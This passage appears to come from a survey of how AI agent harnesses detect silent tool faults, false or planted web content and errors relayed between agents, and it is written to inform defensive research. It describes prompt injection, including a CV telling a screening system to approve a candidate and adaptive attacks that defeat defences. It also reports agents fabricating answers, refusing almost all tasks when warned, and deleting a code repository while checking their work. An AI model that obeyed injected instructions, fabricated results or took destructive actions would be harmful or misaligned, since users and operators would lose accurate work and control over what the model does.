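Without a check, these models were wrong about as often on average as the open-weight ones (70.2% against 74.0%). Sol was the most accurate model on fault-free tasks and the most often wrong under faults, but it responded well to a warning. When the researchers told the models to run the test themselves, wrong answers nearly disappeared, but so did most of the correct answers on fault-free tasks, apparently because the models began to refuse almost everything. It is unclear why warnings also lowered fault-free accuracy, since a healthy service passes the test. Dip and colleagues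 ran these models on a company's internal platform and can publish only the answer counts, not the logs.

### What abstaining costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers by abstaining rather than finding the right ones. Under faults, it gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably come from the fault in which the service ignores "not". That fault rarely made the agent's own count wrong, but it made the harness's extra queries unreliable.

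Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the "reject option", a rule that lets a classifier decline to answer, to a 1970 paper by Chow. Researchers usually measure coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Risk alone is misleading because a system can lower it by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

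If a quarter of all tasks have a silent fault, an unguarded agent in the experiment answers 90% of tasks and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong, while SilentGuard answers 67% and gets 3.3% wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, the unguarded agent gives about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones, and SilentGuard gives about 650 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. SilentGuard therefore loses about 30 correct answers but avoids about 200 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

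The trade-off is worse for faults the test was not designed to catch. After finalizing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, while correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that keep the identity true.

The harness could also repair the count by computing it through other queries. On the faults it was built for, this repair gave the right count in 57.3% of runs, far more than SilentGuard did. On the six new faults, it returned 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks and labelled 49 wrong repairs as verified. A user can't tell these wrong repairs from correct answers and may trust them more than an unlabelled number.

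SilentGuard did better on real services. On the nine public APIs with one filter misnamed in the documentation, it reduced wrong counts from 89.8% to 21.3% of runs and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The count identity contributed little to this improvement, since a much simpler check did as well without it (21.0% wrong). Before sending a request, the harness compared the request's filter names with the service's published list and rejected any name not on it. This alerted the agents to the fault, and they could then correct the name.

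Checking filter names against a list does not catch wrong values. When the documentation for iNaturalist, the wildlife database, gave the right filter name but the wrong date format, every agent protected only by the list reported a wrong count. SilentGuard can also replace a filter's value and check whether the count changes. With this test, 20.0% of answers were still wrong and only 2.9% were correct, so it was mostly abstaining again.

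Abstaining is also the wrong response if the fault will soon clear. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call was faulty, a harness that sent every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the harness also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run.

### Warnings that name another tool

Warnings did little for the counting agents but worked much better in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). The system in that paper learns its checks, called outcome contracts, from runs without faults. If there are at least three examples of a price and all are positive, the system checks that later prices are positive. It also learns the type of each field, which fields repeat a value from the request, which categories occur, and simple linear relations between numbers. When a result breaks a contract, the system keeps the result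 and appends a note that names the broken property and lists other tools that could do the same job, but the agent is free to ignore the note.

On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. When paired runs had different outcomes, the agent with notes completed the task in 62 pairs and the unassisted agent in 7. A fifth model, from another company, completed 20 of the 80 tasks with the notes and 5 without them.

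Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied the content of the note. In one experiment, two models completed 29 of 114 tasks without a warning, 30 with a general warning attached to every result, and 43 when the warning also listed alternative tools. Nearly all of this gain came from the larger model. In another experiment, a precise description of the fault worked no better than the general warning, although the study could have missed a difference of less than about 18 percentage points. The agents apparently benefited mainly from learning which other tools they could use.

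This helps explain why the two studies disagree about warnings. ToolMaze's faults are visible to a reader, and many of its tasks offer a substitute tool. In Dip and colleagues' study, the catalogue was the only source of its counts, so a warned agent could either abstain or report the suspect number. The study also tested a warning that named recovery tools. Wrong answers fell to 37.2%, compared with 70.1% for the plain warning, but the agents did not find the right count with those tools, so correct answers did not increase.

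Learned contracts also cannot detect a plausible wrong count. A reply of 120 passes because it is a positive whole number in the usual field. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, contracts of this kind flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. Agents were wrong in 72.2% of the runs with a fault.

Panthi and Abdelfattah report a similar limit themselves. They took fault types from published incidents at a company running agents and had someone who had not seen the contracts specify the faults. Detection fell from about 80% on ToolMaze's faults to 46% on these. The system caught 83% of faults that appeared as odd structured values, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. The notes did not raise completion in this test, partly because about two thirds of the tasks succeeded despite the fault. Yet in roughly one in five of the traceable unassisted runs, the corrupted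 value reached a later tool call or the final answer, and the benchmark still counted most of those runs as successes. A high completion rate can therefore include runs with errors that a user would care about.

### Comparing the answer with the tool outputs

A harness can also wait for the final answer and compare it with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues, whose test environment is called RetryRealistic, built a Monitor that does this in four stages:

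1. Code extracts the main values in the answer. If none of them appears in any tool output, the Monitor objects.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recomputes the value from the rows that the agent retrieved. It does this before stage 1 objects, because a correct total may not appear in any output.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

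After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once, but it does not have to. The Monitor also has a second, stronger model that can advise the agent after each step once an error has appeared. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without stage 4, 13.4% of answers were fabricated and 54.7% were correct. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the comparison. In an early version, a model alone decided whether to object. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

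The Monitor reduced fabrication least for truncated data, the fault that had caused the most fabrication, with the rate falling only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted, because it is triggered only by an error and truncated data produces none. But triggering it earlier would not have solved the problem. The agent that reported $32,000 from half a sales table had added its rows correctly, so code that recomputes the total from the same rows would also get $32,000 and the answer would pass the check.

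A check that only compares an answer with the tool outputs tests whether the model reported its sources faithfully, not whether the sources are right. If a catalogue tool returns 120 when the true count is 30, an agent that reports 120 passes the check, and an agent that somehow knew the true count and reported 30 would fail. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial agents, gives each claim two separate verdicts, one for support and one for truth. A claim is grounded if the record of the run supports it. It is verified if it is true, refuted if it is false, and unverified if neither can be established. Under these definitions, the answer of 120 would be both grounded and refuted.

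Checking whether an answer is grounded in tool outputs is still useful because models invent and misattribute figures. But finding the same number somewhere in an output is weak support, since a matching "120" might be a count of mouse samples. *TRACER* (2026) requires the agent to attach an exact quotation from a tool output to each sentence, so that code can confirm the quotation. *NumTrace* (2026) records exactly where each number came from, what it measures, the organisation, period and unit it applies to, and any formula used to derive it. A real quotation may still fail to support the claim attached to it, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, treats "cited" and "supported" as different relations.

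In tasks with strict rules, code can directly check whether the evidence supports an answer. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B a table of five candidates with one value missing. The model had to name the only candidate that qualified or answer "not established", and its instructions forbade guessing. One tool call would have supplied the missing value. In 33 of 512 responses, the model named a candidate without making the call, although the value could have changed the answer. Bronder's program found these cases without knowing the correct answer, by filling in each possible value and checking whether the answer stayed the same.

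The harness can then obtain the missing value instead of blocking the answer. In a test with 64 such tables, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. After the harness fetched the value, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones. Bronder also replayed the 33 original cases. The model withdrew its answer every time it received a value that contradicted it, but never when it received a reply in the same format with no information. The method requires the tool to return correct values and the rules to be precise enough for a program to compute the answer. Not every model has the problem, since a Gemma 4 model made the call in all 512 of its runs.

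### Model judges

If no rule fits the task, a harness can have a language model judge the work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected the work of customer-service agents in a simulated shop. The judge used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and could not see the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed episodes (61%), for less than one cent each. It also rejected 16 of 92 successful ones (17%).

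Whether it is worthwhile to withhold results that the judge rejects depends on how often the agent fails. In this sample, more than half of the episodes had failed, so the judge rejected about five failures for every success. If only 100 of 1,000 episodes failed, the same judge would reject about 61 failures and 157 successes. It would then be useful only if accepting a failure did more than two and a half times as much harm as withholding a success. Zhang, Xu and Chen's formula for the value of a check omits the harm of withholding a success, because it counts a successful episode as a success even when the judge withholds it.

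A judge at the end also comes too late to prevent damage, because the agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order by the time the judge rejects the episode. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check from enforcement during the run, which can stop an action before it happens. The best time to catch a false observation is before the model reads it.

Judges do better when they can gather evidence. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking coding agents' work. In four, a separate model received the task and ran its own tests on the finished program. This raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 points and increased costs by 13% to 25%. In three others, the harness rejected the agent's work and prompted it to continue, without identifying a specific fault.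 This raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points and increased costs by 60% to 76%. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the two approaches produced similar gains, but using a separate model was again much cheaper.

Checking can also cause harm. In one run, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a code repository to test it again from the start. It lost part of the setup and failed a task that it had passed without the instructions.

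### What each check needs

Postconditions are more familiar as checks on actions, but they can also check tool results. Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University built ToolGate, a harness that adds a tool's result to its store of trusted facts only if the result meets a postcondition written for that tool, and otherwise discards it. (It is unrelated to the classifier for visual tools of the same name.) The logical guarantee they describe covers only what the postconditions check, which is format, type, permitted range and consistency with facts already in the store, so a false count of 120 could still be admitted.

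The table compares the main kinds of check.

| Check | What it needs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | A rule written for each tool or action, and often a way to read the environment | An outdated copy can make a completed action look unfinished |
| Invariant, such as the count identity | Extra queries, and a service that supports "not" | Dip and colleagues found none on fault-free tasks or in 25 queries to live services |
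| Published list of filter names | A complete and current list | A missing entry would block a valid request |
| Learned contract | Enough examples without faults | Panthi and Abdelfattah found them in 1.39% of fault-free results |
| Provenance | A log of tool outputs, with a source for each claim | Kaynar and colleagues saw code misread what some tasks asked for and reject correct answers |
| Model judge | Another model call, and preferably evidence from outside the agent | 13.9% of fault-free runs for Dip and colleagues' judge, even with the extra queries |

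Even a low rate of false warnings can add up, because an agent reads many results in one run. Panthi and Abdelfattah's system gave at least one false warning in 14 of 114 fault-free tasks. The warnings turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures, so they did no net harm. If the system had withheld the results instead, the agents might not have been able to continue. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result only when an exact check fails, and gives a warning when a learned check fails. This division is sensible because a harness should act less firmly on checks that are wrong more often.

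Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public APIs to see how widely exact checks can be used, since such checks might exist only for neat, structured data. They classified 84 operations and found that 61 allowed at least one exact check, including all 43 that search or list records. The count identity applied to 25 operations. For 56, the harness could swap the value in a filter and see whether the result changed, and for 47 it could confirm that each returned record met the filter. All 84 had a published list of parameters.

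These figures show that exact checks are not limited to counting, but they do not fully answer the objection. Only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its identifier allowed an exact check. If a service returns the wrong address for one customer, there is often nothing to add up or compare. Dip and colleagues classified the operations from documentation and tested only some of the checks. They also chose well-documented services and expect a smaller share of operations to allow exact checks when tools return free text. A web page usually has no filter to swap or total to compare, so a harness has to look for a second source.

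## False, outdated and hostile web content

When an agent doubts a web page, its second source is usually another web page. How much the second page helps depends on why the first one is wrong. The first page may contain an honest mistake, such as a typing error, it may be out of date, like last year's railway timetable, or someone may have written it to mislead.

Checking a second page will often expose an honest mistake, because two authors who work separately seldom make the same one. Outdated facts are harder to catch this way, because pages written before the change all give the old value and may outnumber the current ones for years. Someone who wants to mislead can publish the same plausible error in several places.

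Yang and colleagues found, using altered search results, that models adopt absurd errors less often than plausible ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an error more often when it matches an answer they already treat as possible. A hostile author can aim for such a match, whereas an honest mistake produces one only by chance.

### Three pages that agree

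Suppose a user asks for the height of a waterfall, and three pages all say 84 metres. If three teams measured it separately, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong result matches another wrong one 5% of the time, then

P(wrong | three measurements agree) = (0.1³ × 0.05²) / (0.9³ + 0.1³ × 0.05²) ≈ 0.000003

If only one team measured the waterfall and the other two pages copied its figure, the pages will agree even if the team was wrong, so the chance of error stays at 10%.

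Now suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has planted a false height on all three pages, and that they otherwise report separate measurements. Then

P(planted | three pages agree) ≈ 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.027

The agreement slightly raises the chance of deception, from 2% to 2.7%, because planted pages always agree, while genuine measurements agree only 73% of the time. If the same person could plant ten pages, agreement among all ten would raise the chance to 5.5%.

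The agent therefore needs to know where each page got its figure. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this origin the evidence root and counts two sources as independent only if their roots differ. Two newspapers that reprinted the same press release share a root, but they would have different roots if each had sent its own reporter to the event. Medical reviewers follow a similar rule from the Cochrane Handbook, which is to link all the papers that report the same study (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, 2026).

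Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample, only about 28% of the collection, lacked many of the matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

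Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models reports about invented people, so the models had no background knowledge to draw on. The table shows what percentage of 80 false claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
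| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Copies strongly influenced the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time and should have treated three copies the same way. Instead, it accepted none of the claims, and it stopped accepting true ones as well. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

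A harness can instead remove copies of a report before the model sees them. In a test with claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, Metales and colleagues showed Phi-4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this filter, Phi-4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, Phi-4 accepted 9% when the copies were nearly identical and 14% when a model had reworded them, but it also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The filter finds reworded copies by comparing names and figures, since an independent report usually adds new ones. It recognized only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, because journalists add details too. It also can't help if several sites agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

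### One false page among true records

A research agent runs many searches before it writes an answer, so it has more chances to find contrary evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether agents use them. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The altered version of the task adds one short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

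The table gives the results in percent for the four models that did well without the false page. The last column covers only tasks that each model had solved without that page.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
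| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run with the false page, but it made fewer searches (an average of 4.5 instead of 7.1) and found a complete set of records in only 16 runs instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records and the false page at once, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could reconcile the evidence but often stopped searching before it had enough. In some runs, however, the agent gave the false answer even after retrieving a record that refuted it.

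The false page has an advantage in this benchmark because it is the only page that states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false page still present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. The large drops in the table are therefore most relevant to questions that no reliable page answers directly.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised the same score from 12 to 28. An instruction that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67, but the researchers wrote that instruction knowing what kind of false page the agent would see.

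Agents that write long reports have a similar weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 report-writing tasks to two open-source research agents, each running on three models, and added documents that supported a specific false conclusion. No report endorsed that conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document and 58.3% did with five. The other four added little because a single document was often convincing enough, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the news experiment.

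The timing of the false documents mattered more than their number. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were available from the start, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before it wrote the report. The rate was presumably higher in the second case because the agent had no searches left to find contradicting evidence.

The three models behind these agents had all classified the same documents as misleading when asked to check them one at a time. An agent can therefore miss a falsehood during research that its own model would catch in a focused check. The result doesn't show that models are good at spotting falsehoods in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including these three, had all recognized as misleading.

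Adding such a check afterwards helped only partly. One of the agents adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to verify claims lowered this to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%, but it searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again. *SafeSearch* (2025) also found that reminders in the prompt gave limited protection, using 300 test cases with unreliable search results.

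### Guidance that used to be correct

Agents also rely on manuals, recipes and records of how someone completed a task. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu et al., 2026) tests what happens when such guidance is flawed. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, includes navigation, cooking, a dungeon game and tasks on realistic websites. The guide may omit steps, describe them vaguely or include false ones. It may also be outdated, for example because roadworks now block a street. Every task remains solvable, and the environment contains clues that the guide is flawed.

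The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in two of the settings.

| Task | Who attempted it | Correct guide | Outdated guide | False guide | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | People | 96 | 78 | 72 | 44 |
| Navigation | GPT-4.1 mini | 85 | 65 | 72 | 30 |
| Navigation | Qwen3-235B | 58 | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| Game | People | 61 | 78 | 44 | 33 |
| Game | GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 42 | 12 | 16 |
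| Game | Qwen3-235B | 69 | 42 | 26 | 8 |

An outdated guide lowered the two models' scores by 20 to 28 points, but in three of the four comparisons it was still much better than no guide, since most of its content was still true. An agent that discarded everything old would therefore lose useful information. Fu and colleagues suggest that flawed guidance may make people more attentive, which would explain why they did better in the game with an outdated guide. Only five people took part, so their result may be due to chance.

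In one cooking task, the guide told the agent to harvest corn at a farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent then found corn in the store but didn't buy it, because the guide said it should come from the farm. It prepared the dish without corn.

Adding a warning that the guide might be flawed, along with an example of how to recover, raised success in the cooking task from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients had gone missing, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the guide was correct. The warning did not help with navigation. The models tested were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may notice changes more reliably.

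### Checking a claim from the web

An agent that compares sources will often find that they disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. It also cites an earlier finding that models often ignore such conflicts and answer too confidently.

The right response depends on the reason for the conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates outdated information from genuine disagreement, such as studies with different results. According to *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a model should prefer recent and credible sources if a fact has changed, present both sides if experts disagree, correct a false claim if better sources refute it, and decline to answer if the evidence is insufficient.

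If one page gives a waterfall's height as 84 metres and another as 79, the agent should first trace each figure to the original measurement. It may find that the first comes from a 2015 survey and the second from a survey done after a rockfall in 2024. The agent can then report 79 metres and mention the older figure. If it can't trace the figures, it should give the user both and say that they conflict.

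A page published yesterday may repeat a measurement from ten years ago, so the agent needs to know when the measurement was made. Always preferring the newest page helps the agent avoid outdated facts, but a hostile author can easily exploit this rule by putting a false recent date on a page.

Apparent authority can also mislead agents. When Zhu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, it adopted the documents' false conclusion in 54% of its reports if the documents named a prestigious institution as their source, compared with 8% if they named an obscure one. Anyone can put an institution's name on a document, so it would be safer for an agent to look for the claim on the institution's own website.

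*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference. An agent should therefore trace claims to their origin before it weighs them. One sensor reading or first-hand document from a source with separate access to the fact is stronger evidence than ten more articles about the same press release.

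### When a page gives orders

A hostile page may also contain text addressed to the agent. Prompt injection happens when a model follows an instruction in content that it should treat only as data. For example, a system that screens job applications might follow an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with attacks on databases. A well-designed database program sends commands and data separately, so the database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model receives everything as one text and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore instructions there, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

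Detection of hostile web content is unreliable. A filter for known phrases misses rewordings, and a model used as a filter has to read the hostile text, which may manipulate it too. Attackers also adapt to defences, unlike accidental faults. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attack success against defences of this kind rose from near zero in the original tests to more than 90%.

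Recent models are much harder to hijack. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal a secret.

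Attacks through outside content remain more successful than attacks typed directly into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.87% chance each time would have just over a 50% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. The two companies' tests use different attacks and scoring, so these figures can't be used to rank their models.

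### Separating reading from acting

Since a model may always be fooled, David C recommends limiting what it can do with ordinary code. He names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
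2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns values such as a name or a number.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy that takes into account where the data came from.

If a user asks for the waterfall's height by email, the program sets the recipient before either model reads a web page. A page that tells the agent to write to someone else has no effect, because the model that reads it can't send email and the program contains no such step. The policy still has to be strict, because if a system merely permits email, an injected instruction may cause the agent to send private data in a message that looks normal (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

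A simpler measure is to withdraw tools once the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol proves that injections can't leak any private data beyond what the task itself would have revealed, provided that the harness withdraws every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted page and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of the agent's actions. The measure also restricts legitimate tasks, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

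Research agents are hard to protect by fixing their plan in advance, because what they read determines what they search for next. Dongol's proof requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call.

These designs restrict actions but don't check facts. Dongol notes that an injection can still corrupt the reading model's answer, and a false statement can do so without any injection. If the waterfall is 60 metres high and a planted page lists its height as 84 metres, the reading model returns 84, the program emails that figure to the right person, and the call passes every policy check.

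## How a wrong observation spreads between agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and send each other messages, usually in plain language. One agent's output becomes another's observation, so any error in it is an external fault for the receiver. Messages often omit the source needed to check them. For example, when one agent reads a web page and passes on only a number, the receiver can't check the number against the page.

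### How a count becomes an accepted fact

Suppose three agents prepare the lung study. A reader queries the tissue catalogue, an analyst plans the study, and a writer drafts the proposal. The catalogue again fails to apply the organ filter and returns 120 instead of 30.

| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Its own query, a success code and the count 120 | "The catalogue lists 120 human lung samples. I did not check that it applied the organ filter." |
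| Analyst | The reader's two sentences | "We have 120 lung samples, enough for a study of 100." |
| Writer | The analyst's sentence | "The institute's 120 lung samples are sufficient for the study." |

The first handoff drops the exact query, and the second drops the source and the doubt. Each summary is reasonable on its own, since a planner mainly needs the number. But the reader had the filters it had used and could have tested the count with two more queries. Nothing in the writer's input shows that there was a filter to test. The data-processing inequality applies at every handoff, so the writer can't recover what the analyst left out by reasoning further about the analyst's sentence.

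The writer may also trust the number more because it comes from another agent that seems to have checked it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as an error gaining authority each time an agent relays it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

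### Predicting how far an error travels

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed REPA, a model that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how an error spreads. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A language model then compared the two runs at every agent's input and output, scoring the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four problems: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source, and irrelevance to the task.

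REPA describes each agent with two equations:

x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here f lists the errors that reach the agent from outside and from other agents' messages. A describes how much of these errors ends up in the agent's input, and M describes how much of that remains in its output. There are four kinds of error, so A and M are matrices, which can also represent one kind of error leading to another. Yu and colleagues estimate A and M separately for each agent. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the matrices along each route from the inserted error to the answer and adds up the products.

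A chain with one kind of error and invented rates shows how this works. Suppose that, averaged over many runs, the reader passes on 90% of an error, the analyst 80% and the writer 90%. The share that reaches the proposal is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

Now suppose the writer also reads the reader's message directly, and gives it a weight of 0.4 against 0.6 for the analyst's. The share rises to

0.9 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

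The direct route bypasses the analyst, which would have removed some of the error. It also makes improvements to the analyst less effective. If better checking halves the analyst's rate to 40%, the error in the proposal falls by half in the simple chain, but by only about 27% when the writer also reads the reader's message.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing agents, including a chain, a debate and a vote, on questions from HotpotQA. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the inserted error changed the final output. REPA's predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regression that predicted the change directly from the inserted error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with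 an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. REPA is therefore more useful for finding the most vulnerable arrangement than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

The scores measure changes in content, not the probability of a wrong answer, and they depend on the model that assigns them. Yu and colleagues compared this model's scores with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87 out of 1) and weaker agreement on hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the scores behind their main predictions, because those scores came from an earlier procedure.

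In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on where the error entered. When every agent that read the shared input received the false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because other agents still had a correct version. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its multi-agent accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points when the false information reached every agent. A broken catalogue that all the agents query resembles this more damaging case.

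REPA can also help locate a fault. When Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent in a workflow, REPA identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked for suspicious changes at each agent separately. That method has trouble distinguishing an agent that caused an error from one that inherited it. The test used a single artificial fault, so it is weak evidence of how well REPA would locate a plausible false count.

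### Messages damaged on the way

A correct observation can also reach the next agent in damaged form. *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026) studied this in more than 29,000 runs with three models and 100 tasks, which involved websites, software repositories and a simulated company. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Chain:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
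- **Chain with a second route:** the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.
- **Supervisor:** one agent delegates the work, receives the evidence and decides.

The faults removed or delayed messages, replaced them with older ones, cut out required parts, or changed their content. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. This figure partly reflects strict scoring, because some tasks counted as solved only if the expected evidence supported the result. One run, for example, failed despite a correct answer.

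Some faults were much easier to notice than others. A lost or late evidence message always produced an immediate signal in the failed runs with complete records. There was no such signal in 76.2% of the failures where part of the content was missing, or in 26.3% of those where the content had changed. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern with truncated tool output.

An agent's ability to recover from a lost message depended on when the message was lost. The table shows the percentage of website administration tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash still completed after losing one of three kinds of message. It includes only tasks that succeeded when no fault occurred.

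| Arrangement | Request to the worker | Observation from the website | Evidence from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervisor | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Chain with a second route | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

In these tasks, the worker kept consulting the website, so it could often replace a lost observation. In 82 of 110 runs with the first two arrangements, it later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. After handing over its evidence, the worker made no further calls, so the evidence was lost unless it was also sent by the second route.

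Across all faults, the arrangement with a second route completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. In a matched comparison, switching to this arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. The experiment's design strongly favours this result, because the second route carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault was injected. Both routes also start at the worker, so if the worker has accepted a count of 120 from the catalogue, both will deliver 120.

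The researchers also tested a harness that checked whether a message contained the required evidence and read the environment again if it didn't. In one experiment, combining this check with safe resending of lost messages rescued all 18 runs of the chain when only the first handoff was corrupted, but none when the same fault also corrupted the new evidence. Forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence doesn't help either, because it repeats the false information.

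### Which faults a team absorbs

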